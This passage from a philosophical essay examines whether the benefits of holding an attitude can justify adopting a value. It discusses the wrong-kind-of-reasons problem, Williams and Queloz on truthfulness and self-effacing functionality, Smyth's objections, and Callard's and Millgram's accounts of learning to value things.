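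Sharadin doubts that shared reasons exist in the way Schroeder needs. Schroeder tried to derive shared reasons for admiration from its tendency to make people emulate those they admire, but someone can admire a lifelong rainforest campaigner without feeling any urge to do the same. Schroeder also appealed to a general reason to avoid representing things falsely. Sharadin points out that this could give people reasons not to admire those who lack merit, but no reasons to admire those who have it.

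Sharadin prefers to start from correctness, as Brentano did when he said that a thing is good if loving it is correct. (Sven Danielsson and Jonas Olson returned to Brentano's idea in 2007.) Some things are subject to a standard simply because of what they are. A map of the London Underground should represent the network accurately, while a paint splatter that happened to look just like the map would not have to. In the same way, Sharadin argues, a belief should be true and admiration should have an admirable object. Right-kind reasons for an attitude are evidence that it meets its standard. He supports this with the example of imagination, which has no such standard. If a billionaire offers you a million dollars to imagine that a party will win an election, the money doesn't seem to be the wrong kind of reason to imagine it.

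On this account, the threat is the wrong kind of reason because it isn't evidence that the demon is admirable. If valuing also has a standard, presumably that its object is worth valuing, then the relief in version B is the wrong kind of reason too, because it isn't evidence that the animals aren't worth caring about.

But nobody can apply the test without some view of what makes a thing worth caring about. Sharadin accepts this. Some people in the eighteenth century thought that chastity made a woman admirable, so they would have counted evidence of it as a right-kind reason to admire her. Some utilitarians think that a person is blameworthy if blaming her does good, so for them the benefits of blame are right-kind reasons. A community that believed that nothing burdensome could deserve concern would likewise count the burden as a right-kind reason to stop caring. Sharadin would say that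 such a community is mistaken about what deserves concern. That may be true, but people often disagree about this when their values are changing.

Cosker Rowland defends a test that is less open to this difficulty. A reason for a favourable attitude is of the wrong kind if it depends on the further consequences of your own having that attitude, as the demon's threat clearly does. A possible counterexample is a woman so modest that your admiration would embarrass her. Her modesty may be a good, right-kind reason to admire her, even though it is described by a consequence of your admiration. Rowland replies that she would be just as admirable if someone else's admiration embarrassed her, whereas the demon's threat gives you a reason only because he will punish someone if you, in particular, don't admire him.

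If one extends this test to reasons for losing a value, each member's relief in version B is a reason of the wrong kind, because it depends on losing her own concern. The money is less straightforward because the community saves it only when enough members stop caring. The test therefore covers the money only if one treats the concern as belonging to the community as a whole. Another drawback of extending the test is that it would seem to rule out waiting for the laboratory result.

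Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen instead propose that a right-kind reason has a dual role, both justifying the attitude and appearing in it as its ground. They argue that someone who admires a woman for her courage should be able to conclude directly that her courage makes her admirable, which is possible only if courage is already part of the admiration. Beliefs don't usually contain their grounds in this way, so a right-kind reason for a belief has to serve as a premise. For example, you can conclude that it is raining from the fact that your cat is wet, but you can't conclude that your problem has a solution from the fact that believing so is comforting.

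The proposal handles the original demon well, but its authors came to think that it fails for Tersman's demon, whose determination to punish people who don't admire him would play both roles. They rejected the conclusion that this determination makes him admirable, because it makes him worse.

Justin D'Arms suggested a repair based on the idea that each emotion has a characteristic concern. People feel shame about what they see as weaknesses, and admire what they see as strengths. The demon's victim admires the demon's determination as a strength, but her admiration is justified by her wish to avoid punishment, which has nothing to do with strength. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought this might work for admiration, although "strength" may itself be a term of value, in which case the analysis explains one value by another. They doubted that it could work for desire or preference, which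 don't seem restricted to any particular sort of feature. The demon could then demand that people desire some state of affairs for its own sake, on the ground that he will punish them if they don't.

The dual-role proposal doesn't apply easily to version B, because an absence of concern contains no grounds. But suppose the members had come to resent the animals for costing so much, and the resentment had driven out their concern. They would hold the expense against the animals, and the expense would also justify the resentment, in so far as resentment rid them of an expensive concern. The expense would therefore play both roles, although the animals had done nothing to deserve resentment. People are more likely to encounter a case like this than Tersman's demon.

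*Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First's Reasons Aren't Facts)* argues that no solution is possible as long as philosophers identify reasons with facts, because a solution has to separate the two kinds of reason completely. A single fact can certainly be a reason of both kinds. The animals' suffering makes them worth caring about and also makes caring about them painful.

### Diane's indirect method

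Since people can rarely take up an attitude just because it would benefit them, they usually need an indirect method, such as the treatment in version B. Some philosophers think indirect methods are defective in themselves. Richard Moran holds that a person who deliberates properly need do nothing more to believe her conclusion. If she has to work on herself, she has lost authority over her attitude and is merely controlling it.

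Gertler, in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, disagrees, and describes Diane, who finds the arguments against free will compelling. Diane concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame, and she tries to persuade her friends of this. Then she sees an oil executive getting out of his SUV, scratches the car with her keys, and thinks he deserved it. On reflection, she realises that her feelings don't match her conclusion. She takes up mindfulness meditation because she has good evidence that it weakens the hold of such feelings, and in time she stops blaming people.

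Gertler argues that Diane's change of attitude is rational even though meditation is not reasoning and doesn't assess whether indignation is justified. Diane changed because of the arguments, and because she was committed to believing what the evidence supports. If a new argument persuaded her that people are responsible after all, she would come to accept that too, directly or by further effort. Gertler thinks the attitude is Diane's own for the same reasons. If Diane had brainwashed a friend into sharing it, the friend's own view of the evidence would not have explained the friend's belief. Gertler grants that an ideally rational person would not have needed to meditate, and that Diane must have responded directly to reasons at some point, if only in judging where the arguments led.

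Like Diane's meditation, the treatment in version B removed a feeling without assessing it. But Diane meditated to bring her feelings into line with her judgement, whereas the members of version B believed that the animals suffered as much as ever, so the treatment made their feelings diverge from their judgement. Diane's new attitude can count as learned if her reasoning about free will was responsive to the truth, though the meditation alone would have calmed her whether or not her reasoning was.

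So Diane's case shows that an indirect method needn't disqualify a change of attitude, but it doesn't show that benefits can justify one. Gertler says that if Diane had set out to become a sceptic about moral responsibility because her colleagues were sceptics and it would help her get tenure, her belief would have rested on reasons of the wrong kind. Gertler's account also leaves open whether the belief would have been Diane's own, since it gives only a sufficient condition for a belief to be one's own.

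Someone who thinks that benefits are real reasons can say more in favour of this careerist Diane. Tenure might be a strong reason to hold the belief, and meditation a sensible way to acquire it, but she would have learned nothing about whether people deserve blame. Similarly, the hedonist who sets out to love knowledge because it will make her happy has, on this view, a real reason to love it. She may be entirely reasonable in spending years trying, even if she never discovers anything that makes knowledge worth loving for its own sake.

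## The view that a value adopted for its usefulness can become one's own

Suppose the hedonist succeeds. After several years among scholars, she loves knowledge for its own sake and would go on studying even if it stopped making her happy. Several philosophers hold that this value can become fully her own even though she adopted it for its benefits, because a person's reasons for acquiring a value may differ from her reasons for living by it. Bernard Williams made a stronger claim about truthfulness, arguing that it could serve people's needs only if they valued it for its own sake.

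### Choosing an end and pursuing it

A *final end* is something a person pursues for its own sake and not as a means. Theories of rational choice usually take such ends as given and cover only how to achieve them. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz argues that people can also choose final ends rationally, and he tries to show this using only ordinary reasoning about means.

Schmidtz begins with a two-mile run. You might run just to be out running, in which case the run is a final end, or you might run for the sake of your health. You might also run to get some exercise, in which case the run is a way of exercising rather than a step towards it. To these he adds the *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery, which one achieves by coming to have other ends.

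His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She wants to settle on a career, so she decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself. She chose surgery because she wanted a career, but that isn't why she operates on people now.

One might object that this can't happen. If Kate took up surgery as a means to having a career, then surgery is still a means, whatever it feels like to her. Schmidtz replies that this is a claim about human psychology, not a truth of logic, and not a very plausible one. He loves to write. He may have known, when he began to cultivate the taste, that good things happen to people who love to write, and the taste may have helped him get a job at a research university. If the objection were sound, his career would always be his ultimate reason for writing, and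 he could have no wish to write after he retired.

Kate's teenage wish to settle on a career also differs from most further ends in that she kept her reasons for doing surgery after it went away. The wish went away as soon as she had settled on a career. Had she instead become a surgeon purely for the prestige, she would have lost her reason to go on if she stopped caring about prestige. She may still be glad to have a career. Schmidtz compares this to his car, which he always values but has to pursue only if the parking brake fails on a hill.

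The hedonist's position is less secure than Kate's. Schmidtz mentions someone who would be healthier if he ate broccoli for its taste and not for his health. That gives him a reason to acquire the taste, but only as long as he wants to be healthy. Likewise, the hedonist still wants to be happy after she has come to love knowledge, so if that love began to make her miserable, she would have the same sort of reason to get rid of it that she once had to acquire it.

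Schmidtz doesn't think people usually acquire final ends by a simple act of will. Someone who wants a person to love can't just decide to love the next one he meets. He spends time with someone, gets used to making her happy, and grows into the commitment. Kate, too, will find surgery worthy of her devotion only if all goes well. (She may even have chosen it partly for reasons she expected to appreciate later, which raises a problem of its own.)

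In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), Harry Frankfurt asked why people need final ends. Part of his answer was that a life without them would be aimless and boring, so it matters to us that we care about something, apart from how much the thing itself matters. Frankfurt also held that a person who cared about nothing could not choose what to care about, because they would have no way to compare the options. Schmidtz agrees that people need some fixed ends to begin with but thinks they can later leave these behind.

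Schmidtz himself proposes survival as a starting point. People who have things to live for are more likely to survive, so the wish to survive gives them a reason to find some. Once they have found them, they need to survive in order to pursue them, so survival is no longer just something they happen to want. This reasoning is circular, but he thinks the circle is harmless because every step is an empirical claim about what helps with what.

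Having something to live for is useful, but a feud or a cult can provide it as well as surgery can, so the usefulness of caring about something doesn't show that it deserves the care. Schmidtz's argument is about whether Kate chose rationally. A sceptic about wrong-kind reasons could accept all of it, because choosing a career is an action and nobody denies that benefits are reasons for action. Her case adds that the need which led her to a value doesn't determine how she goes on to hold it.

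Whether Kate's devotion is a learned value depends on details that Schmidtz leaves open. Her need to settle on something would have made her devoted to something, but not necessarily to surgery. If she would have given up surgery on finding that it did patients no good, her devotion depended partly on what surgery is like. If she would have grown equally attached to any field she had enrolled in, her devotion is installed, even though surgery deserves it.

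C. Thi Nguyen describes a much quicker way of taking up an end in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In what he calls striving play, people adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. In the party game Twister, for example, the fun is in falling over, but it is fun only if the players are really trying not to fall. They easily come to want to stay upright, even though their reason for wanting it is that the game would be dull otherwise. At first sight, they are doing what sceptics about wrong-kind reasons say is impossible, which is wanting something because it is useful to want it.

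A sceptic could answer that playing is an action, and that trying to stay upright is part of it. The change also seems to be easy because it is shallow. A Twister player drops her goal when the game ends or somebody gets hurt, and she would have misunderstood the game if she were still upset about falling a week later. Games show that people can pursue a goal wholeheartedly for an evening because doing so is enjoyable, but they hardly show that people could come to value a firm or a forest in the same way.

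### Truthfulness as a shared value

Williams applied a similar idea to whole societies in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagined a small group of people with a common language, no writing and little technology. They need to know about the dangers and opportunities around them. Since they are in different places at different times, they do best by pooling what each finds out. The pool's reliability depends on their taking care to form true beliefs and saying what they believe. Williams called these dispositions Accuracy and Sincerity.

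One person's sincerity mostly benefits others. Someone who told the truth only when it suited him would draw on the shared pool of information while adding little to it, and would mislead people whenever he could gain by it. If everyone did this, the pool would be useless. The group therefore needs its members to value truthfulness for its own sake.

Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, describes Williams's imaginary society as a model rather than history, meant to show which human needs truthfulness meets. The method, which Queloz calls *pragmatic genealogy*, explains why people have a practice by showing how a simplified group with similar needs would develop it.

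Williams tried to get from the need for truthfulness to its value by proposing two conditions that are together enough to make something an intrinsic good, though he allowed that some intrinsic goods might not meet them. First, it must be necessary, or nearly necessary, for satisfying basic human needs and purposes that people treat the thing as an intrinsic good. Second, they must be able to treat it as one coherently.

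Coherence requires that people be able to make sense of the value "from the inside", by relating it to their emotions and to other things they value. The ancient Greeks, for example, understood truthfulness through honour and shame. People in other periods have connected it with equality, self-respect and freedom from manipulation. Someone who sees only that it would be good if everybody valued truthfulness has not yet made any of these connections, and so does not yet value truthfulness.

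Admiration for the demon comes nowhere near meeting these conditions. No basic human need depends on it, and his victim can't connect it with anything else she admires. The recruit's self-induced devotion to her firm may be more coherent, if she has found something in its products that fits with her other values, but no basic human need requires anyone to be devoted to that firm.

Williams thought that when both conditions hold, it would be odd to say that people are only pretending the thing is good in itself. That would imply that something further is needed to make it *really* good, and he saw no need to assume this. Many moral philosophers do assume it. G. E. Moore, for instance, looked for intrinsic goods by asking what would still be good if it existed all alone. Anyone who thinks that merit is independent of human attitudes will say that Williams explained why people would do well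 to value truthfulness, but left open whether truthfulness deserves to be valued.

### Queloz's four conditions

Queloz finds a general pattern in this example, which he calls *self-effacing functionality*. A practice with this pattern is useful, people don't engage in it for its usefulness, and it is useful only because they don't. He sets out four conditions, which truthfulness illustrates:

1. Functionality: the practice makes a useful difference to the lives of those who engage in it. Truthful people have a supply of information they can rely on.
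2. Autonomy: the motives that keep the practice going don't depend on its being useful in the particular case. A truthful woman tells the truth even when she could gain by lying.
3. Dependence: the practice would break down, or do no good, if people had only motives that depended on its usefulness. Without people who value truthfulness for its own sake, free riders would ruin the pool.
4. Explanatory connection: the practice has such independent motives *because* it would fail without them. It isn't a coincidence that people care about truthfulness in the way the pool requires.

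The third condition excludes many useful habits. People eat sweet fruit because they like it, and the liking may well exist because fruit was good for their ancestors. But if everyone stopped liking fruit, they could go on eating it for their health, so the practice doesn't need the liking. Queloz cites Thomas Nagel's remark that the stricter pattern is common in ethics, as in promise-keeping, property rights and the rule of law.

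Self-effacing functionality differs from a *self-effacing theory*, which is a moral theory that people should, by its own standard, stop believing. In Queloz's pattern, nobody has to forget or disbelieve anything. People can know exactly why truthfulness is useful and remain as truthful as before, as long as its usefulness isn't what keeps them truthful.

The pattern also fits what the sceptics say about single attitudes. Queloz points out that an individual in the imaginary society can't reason her way from needing information to valuing truthfulness for its own sake, any more than the demon's victim can reason her way from the threat to admiration. The group has to come to value truthfulness by other means, presumably by praising honest children and shaming liars. The children learn to care about honesty and may never hear about the pool of information.

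### McGinn's challenge

Colin McGinn, reviewing Williams's book in the *New York Review of Books* in 2003, objected that showing what a virtue is for can reveal only that it has instrumental value. He also thought Williams's account was a thinly disguised form of utilitarianism, since it implied that truthfulness is good because it makes people better off.

This charge was awkward because Williams was one of utilitarianism's best-known critics. He seemed to have fallen into *indirect utilitarianism*, the view that only well-being matters in the end, but that people should often be guided by other things because doing so produces more well-being. Williams had called this position unstable under reflection. An indirect utilitarian is supposed to believe in daily life that truthfulness is valuable in itself, and to believe when she reflects that it is valuable only as a means. These beliefs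 contradict each other, and Williams didn't think she could resolve the contradiction by holding them at different times.

Queloz replies that the contradiction comes from the word "only". Williams, unlike the utilitarian, had no theory on which just one thing is really valuable, so he could say that truthfulness is both valuable in itself and useful. Queloz then separates the two claims further by saying that truthfulness has value in itself, while people's *valuing* it for its own sake is useful, at least when the attitude is common and people know that it is. A person can comfortably believe both, just as she can love her brother and also know that people with loving families live longer.

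The two positions also differ on what justifies valuing truthfulness. The indirect utilitarian holds that the real justification is that it increases well-being. For Williams, the value of truthfulness itself has more authority than the fact that things go better when people believe in it. For him, the usefulness of the belief mainly explains why people have it, although the explanation is reassuring.

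This seems a good answer to the charge of instability, but not everyone can give it. The hedonist can't drop the word "only" and remain a hedonist. If she also loves knowledge for its own sake, she is in the position Williams criticised, and she has to give up hedonism to become stable.

Queloz's reply to McGinn's other point is less satisfying. He says that Williams was defending the intrinsic value truthfulness already has, not trying to give it intrinsic value by showing that it is useful. But the story won't persuade someone who doubts that truthfulness has intrinsic value. A man with a strong inclination to deceive might agree that society would collapse if everybody were like him and still see no reason to stop. The argument gives people who already value truthfulness a reason to be confident in it, but Queloz accepts that it isn't an instrument of conversion.

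A reviewer of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with McGinn that the book's story shows truthfulness to be useful and nothing more. The reviewer adds that one could defend deception in the same way. Plato justified a noble lie by its benefits to the city, and most people would excuse a doctor who lied to a dying child.

Williams's conditions exclude these examples, however. The conditions require that people need to treat the thing as good in itself, and few useful things meet that requirement. The doctor's lie and Plato's both do their good without anyone valuing deception for its own sake. A harder example for Williams would be an unjust state that kept its subjects from starving but could survive only if they loved it. They might need to love it, and with enough patriotic ceremony they might be able to make sense of doing so.

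Queloz also notes that the need for a value can disappear. If a society paid people reliably enough for telling the truth, the payments could in principle serve the purpose that valuing truthfulness serves now. Its members would no longer have a reason to value truthfulness based on the pool of information, but they would keep any other reasons they had, including reasons from their own history and ideals.

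### Smyth's objections

Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, attacks the use of imaginary societies to show that people have reason to keep their practices. He mainly discusses a general form of the argument from Queloz's 2021 book. In outline, the argument is that a practice would solve a problem for the imaginary group, and since our needs and circumstances are similar to theirs, we have some reason to continue the practice too.

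Smyth's *continuity objection* is that the similarity between the imaginary society and the real one often fails in the details that matter. People in an imaginary society might hunt because they would otherwise starve. People in modern Western countries also need food, can make tools and mostly live within half a day's walk of wild animals. In these general terms the two situations are the same, but hardly anyone in those countries depends on hunting for food. Smyth concludes that the real society has to match the imaginary one in every detail that made the practice useful there, including, in this case, scarcity and the lack of anyone else to provide food.

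Even when a society as a whole matches the model, some of its members may not. David Hume argued that people in a small group would agree to respect one another's property because doing so brought them all stability. He recognised that in larger societies a government has to support the rules. Smyth asks what reason someone enslaved by such a government has to follow them. She is property herself, and more of her basic needs would be met if there were no property at all. It would be unconvincing to tell her that she has at least some share in the general stability.

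He also thinks the method can justify far too much. He imagines two hundred elves who come in five colours. They take turns at every job, so nobody gets good at anything and many go hungry. Then one of them suggests that the green elves should hunt and fish, the red ones bring up the children, the brown ones heal the sick, and so on. The elves prosper, and colour becomes important to how they see themselves and one another. Real societies also need a division of labour, and their members differ in skin colour. The same reasoning would therefore imply that racial concepts exist because they solve this problem, and that we have some reason to keep them.

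Smyth intends the conclusion to be absurd and offensive, and says no defender of the method would accept it. He thinks it fails because we already know where racial concepts came from. He cites Charles Mills's historical argument that Europeans came to believe in biologically inferior races because the belief rationalised conquest and slavery, which were profitable.

The elf example is a better argument against the general form of the method than against Williams's version. The general form requires only that the practice would solve the group's problem, whereas Williams required that people could hardly meet their needs in any other way. Sorting by colour was convenient for the elves but not necessary, since they could have drawn lots or let each elf do what she was good at.

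Mills's history is more troubling for the view. Smyth returns to it in answering the claim that imaginary societies are especially good at explaining self-effacing practices. He argues that ordinary history can explain them too. Many participants in the slave trade sincerely believed that Africans were inferior. Nobody reasoned that the belief would make everyone rich, and the practice could not have depended on that thought alone, because it needed sincere believers. If this is right, belief in racial inferiority seems to have met all four of Queloz's conditions among the people who profited from it. It was useful to them, they didn't hold it for its usefulness, it would have been far less useful if they had, and that helps to explain why they came to believe it sincerely.

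It also resembled the motivated value change in version C. So the four conditions can't by themselves distinguish a value that people have reason to trust from a profitable prejudice, and someone who finds that one of her values meets them has learned very little about whether to keep it. Queloz offers the conditions as an account of how some practices work and doesn't claim that whatever meets them is good.

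Defenders of pragmatic genealogy can answer many of these points by adding real history to the model. Smyth's last objection is that the method then becomes ordinary historical inquiry. Once we have checked that our society resembles the imaginary one in every relevant way, we know enough about our own society that we no longer need the imaginary one. Smyth would start with the actual practice, look for evidence that it persists because of some effect, and identify the mechanism by which the effect sustains it. People then have reason to support the practice if they would value that effect when fully informed, and to oppose it if they would not.

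The collapse objection is probably weakest for truthfulness. Smyth allows that an imaginary model could help with practices whose history is largely unknown, though he thinks there are few of these. No one recorded how people first came to care about telling the truth, and Williams believed that every society has some form of this concern. His point about free riders also doesn't depend on the imaginary society, since one could look for the same problem in real groups. But for values that arose more recently, including most of those people argue about, Smyth's advice to look at the record seems right.

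### Queloz on the wrong kind of reason

In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) extends the approach from truthfulness to concepts in general, especially those such as cruelty and chastity that both describe things and give people reasons to act. Someone who uses such a concept in earnest treats certain facts as reasons. Queloz argues that people should look to their needs to decide which concepts they have reason to use. A concept has authority for people to the extent that it serves concerns they identify with and would still endorse after well-informed reflection on them and their origins.

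An obvious objection is that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for adopting a value. Suppose we have the concept of cruelty because it helps us reduce suffering, and a man who has caused someone pointless suffering offers to fund a large campaign against cruelty if nobody thinks of what he did as cruel. Accepting his offer would reduce suffering, but what he did was cruel, and the money has no bearing on whether it was.

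Queloz agrees, and answers by distinguishing reasons *in* the use of a concept from reasons *for* using it. One reason to judge that the man was cruel is that he deliberately caused needless suffering. The concept's usefulness in reducing suffering is a reason to be disposed to make such judgements at all. It isn't a reason for any particular judgement, so it can't compete with the facts about what the man did.

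Queloz illustrates this with a board game. A player who is losing for the fifth time to the youngest player, who always goes first, may reasonably think the rule unfair. The unfairness gives her no reason to believe she is winning, but it gives the game's designers an excellent reason to change the rule. Queloz uses the comparison to argue against Mona Simion, who holds that only evidence-like considerations should lead anyone to revise a concept, just as only evidence should lead them to revise a belief. He thinks she has applied to designers a rule that is meant for players.

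Queloz accepts that, in one sense, we need the concept of cruelty because there is so much cruelty in the world. This may seem a more natural reason for using the concept than one that mentions our needs. But only someone who already uses the concept can see it, so it doesn't help a person who is wondering whether to go on using the concept. She has to step back from it and rely on the rest of what she cares about.

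Another form of the complaint is that needs are merely selfish. Here Queloz draws on Susan Wolf's point that most of what people live for is love, of particular people or of pursuits such as music, rather than moral duty or self-interest. A reason for using a concept can come from love, duty, self-interest or a concern for justice. In *Reasons of Love and Conceptual Good-for-Nothings*, Queloz adds that people who make the complaint often confuse the value of a thing with the value of the concept of it. Knowledge would be valuable to a creature that lived alone, but the creature might have no use for the *concept* of knowledge, which helps people share information.

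This is again close to indirect utilitarianism, but Queloz is careful to distinguish his view from it. A utilitarian judges every concept by its effects on well-being, so if the concept of a human being did badly on that measure, she would have to recommend another. Queloz thinks the thought that a human being is trapped in a burning building has more authority than any such calculation. On his view, reasons for using a concept get their authority from the other things people already care about, so they can't overrule all of those things at once.

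Sceptics about wrong-kind reasons should agree with most of this. Like them, Queloz treats the benefits of a way of thinking as reasons to cultivate it, and keeps them out of the thinking itself. But he also holds that knowing about the benefits should affect how confident people are in their values. A woman who feels ashamed of being unchaste might discover that the concept of chastity mainly serves a wish to control women's sexual behaviour. If she rejects that wish, she has a reason to give up the concept, and with it the shame. Similarly, a person who learns how truthfulness benefits people has a reason to be more confident in it.

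Confidence in a value probably should not rise as easily as it falls. The discovery about chastity suggests that people would have praised it whether or not it deserved praise, which is a reason to reconsider it. Learning that a value is useful may suggest the same thing about that value. The recruit's colleague, who came to love his firm while it was promoting him, would be unwise to become more confident in its products after learning how much his devotion had benefited him.

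Queloz extends the view to oppression. He says that even a concept that oppressors force on someone can have some authority for her, to the extent that using it keeps her safe. The demon case is very similar. The victim would have a reason to adopt a way of thinking in which the demon counts as admirable, but stronger reasons not to, because it would frustrate so much else that she cares about. Queloz also discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society who can't safely ignore the local idea of a "real man". He might knowingly follow it only as a precaution, when his safety depends on it, without letting it shape how he sees himself. That seems wise, but it wouldn't satisfy a demon who demanded sincere admiration.

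### Whether the treatment for concern could pass

The members in version B, who knew that the wild animals were suffering, had reasons for taking the treatment that made them indifferent, just as Kate had reasons for choosing surgery. But Kate could later give reasons that concerned surgery itself, while the members can still explain their indifference only by citing the treatment. Their indifference needs justification in a way that not caring about stamps does not, because the animals are suffering.

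Version B can meet Queloz's four conditions surprisingly easily. The indifference is useful, and once a member has taken the treatment she remains indifferent whether or not it benefits her on a given day. The money doesn't depend on this indifference, because the community could have closed the programmes while still caring about the animals. But the relief does, because members who had merely decided to stop helping would have been miserable, which is why they took the treatment. So as far as the relief is concerned, all four conditions hold, much as they held for the sincere beliefs of slave traders.

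Williams's two conditions are harder to meet. The community had got by for decades while looking after the animals, so its basic needs can't have required anyone to stop caring about them. Those needs might have required it if feeding the animals had meant that children missed meals. The members also struggle to make sense of their indifference from the inside, since they still mind when people suffer and believe that animals suffer too.

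They could try to remedy this. Over the years they might come to value wildness, and to see feeding animals through the winter as a kind of meddling. This would be a value in its own right, which they could connect with their respect for independence, and it might even have some merit. In version C the members have already done something similar. They have arguments for why wild animals don't warrant concern, and their indifference makes sense to them. The community that deceived itself therefore does better on coherence than the one that acted openly.

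Queloz's later account has an answer to version C, because the members have not reflected in a well-informed way on how they came by their view. If they learned that the burden of caring had determined which arguments they questioned, they might no longer endorse that view. In version B, everyone knows what happened, and whether they would endorse the change depends on when they consider it. Before the treatment, concern for the animals was one of the things they cared about, and Queloz doesn't restrict such concerns to human interests, so it would have counted heavily against going ahead. Afterwards that concern is gone, and their remaining concerns may all favour indifference. Whether their approval at that point proves anything is a further question.

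Smyth's question about the enslaved person applies here too. Williams could say that nearly everyone who takes part in the practice of truthfulness gains from it. But the treatment made life easier for the community's members while the animals went hungry in the winter. In an argument from the community's needs, the animals' hunger matters only if someone in the community still minds it.

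## The view that learners act on reasons they cannot yet fully see

A woman who has never cared for classical music doesn't yet hear what music lovers hear in it, so that can't be her reason to start listening. If she goes to concerts anyway, she must have another motive, such as wanting a good grade or wanting to seem cultured. But motives like these could just as easily lead her to take up something worthless. It can then seem that nobody learns to value anything new, because the thing's merit plays no part in the early steps, and by the time people can see the merit, they have already changed.

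Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, states this puzzle as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from the values they already have, they are only working out the implications of who they already were. If it doesn't follow, acquiring it is something that happens to them, not something they do. Deciding to approve of the new value doesn't resolve the dilemma, because a person can judge that they ought to value music, given everything else they value, without yet valuing it.

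### Aspirants and their motives

Callard's solution is a process she calls *aspiration*, in which someone works to acquire a value she only partly grasps. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts two changes in her own life. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she decided that a good guest would enjoy the meat they cooked, and she tried to come to like it. She already valued hospitality and knew exactly what she would gain, so she calls this change *self-cultivation*. When she began a doctorate in classics, the only reason she could have given was that she wanted a fulfilling life. She worked through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see what was good about the work only gradually.

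Aspirants act on what Callard calls *proleptic reasons*. She told Richard Marshall in an interview that a proleptic reason is a defective version of an ordinary reason, and that the person who acts on it acknowledges the defect. A proleptic reason has a "proximate face", which appeals to the aspirant as she is now, and a "distal face", which reflects the motives of the person she is trying to become.

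Callard's main example is two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get it without learning to understand music. Jane would turn down any method that got her the grade but brought her no closer to appreciating music. But she doesn't love music yet. She may have to promise herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and she can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class. Callard adds that a true aspirant is embarrassed that grades matter to her.

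Sceptics about wrong-kind reasons can accept this description. The grade gets Jane to listen, and she hopes that listening will lead her to love music. She isn't trying to love music for the sake of the grade, which the sceptics would say is impossible. The recruit might have used the prospect of promotion in the same way. But if she would gladly have taken the promotion without becoming devoted, she was more like Brad.

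Callard also thinks aspiration fills a gap in Schmidtz's story about Kate. Kate's wish for a career doesn't explain why she settled on surgery. If she picked it at random, Callard says, the transition wasn't something she did. If she chose it to satisfy desires she already had, surgery was a means to an end, which Schmidtz wanted to deny. The remaining possibility is that Kate gradually came to see what was worthwhile about surgery and settled on it for that reason.

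Katsafanas agrees that people do all this but doubts that explaining it takes a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. He kept at it until it became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed and multiplied. Callard argues that Jane's two motives must form one proleptic reason because neither motive alone, nor the two added together, describes her correctly. Katsafanas replies that motives often combine like this. An athlete who wants a real contest wants both to win and to risk losing, and nobody thinks he needs a special kind of reason for that.

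Katsafanas also points out that people rarely fully understand their goals. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she would like to know why, and this seems enough to make sense of what she does. But even if he is right about reasons, Jane differs from Brad in what she would refuse, and that difference matters more for telling learning from the installation of values.

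Callard reverses the assumption in Strawson's dilemma that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. Jane looks up to the music lover she hopes to become and judges her present efforts by that person's values. But the recruit's later self, now devoted to the firm, would also approve of the efforts that produced her. Callard avoids this problem by restricting aspiration to things that really are valuable. She told Marshall that aspiring is a form of learning, and that "you cannot learn what is not the case". Hartman notes in a review of *Aspiration* that, on this view, nobody can aspire to be a gangster.

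A young man might still admire the local gangsters, feel ashamed that he mainly wants their money, and work hard to acquire their sense of honour. His efforts would feel to him much as Jane's feel to her. So a person can't tell whether she is aspiring just by examining her own motives. She also has to be right about what is valuable, which is often what is in dispute. Callard's use of "learning" is stricter than the one in this discussion, where an honest and attentive process can count as learning even if it ends in a mistaken value.

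### Learning from experience what matters

Elijah Millgram thinks people can discover what is worth wanting much as they discover facts. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) describes Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to save it because a replacement would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. Michelle found this thrilling and concluded that she liked reviving living things through her own skill and persistence, and that her next job should involve caring for them.

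Like Jane, Michelle began with a motive that had nothing to do with what she came to value. But she wasn't an aspirant, because she wasn't looking for a new value. Millgram calls her kind of reasoning *practical induction* in his 1997 book of that name. He compares it to ordinary induction, in which people generalise from what they have observed. Michelle instead generalised from her pleasure to a conclusion about what was worth doing.

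Millgram argues that Michelle used her pleasure as evidence that tending trees was desirable, and had not merely found a new way to get the pleasure she had wanted all along. He compares pleasure with the feeling of conviction. If you open the refrigerator and see milk, you feel sure that there is milk. Inquiry usually leaves people surer than they were before, but they inquire to find out what is true. A person who only wanted to feel sure could spend his time with persuasive salesmen. Pleasure in an activity is likewise a judgement that the activity is desirable, which the person makes directly rather than by inference. Millgram adds that people who pursue pleasures they know to be no guide to what is desirable find them hollow and soon stop enjoying them.

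If he is right, the hedonist who came to love knowledge has more evidence than she seemed to, because her enjoyment of studying itself is some evidence. The relief in version B is still no evidence about the animals.

Millgram accepts that pleasure can mislead, as it does with drug addicts. He also considers the objection that people agree much more about what they observe than about what they enjoy. He replies that different things are desirable for different people, and that the remaining disagreements probably don't matter much. That is plausible for jobs and food but not for whether wild animals deserve care. Pleasure can also come from the wrong source. If Michelle's boss had praised her warmly every morning, she might have enjoyed the praise and attributed her pleasure to the tree.

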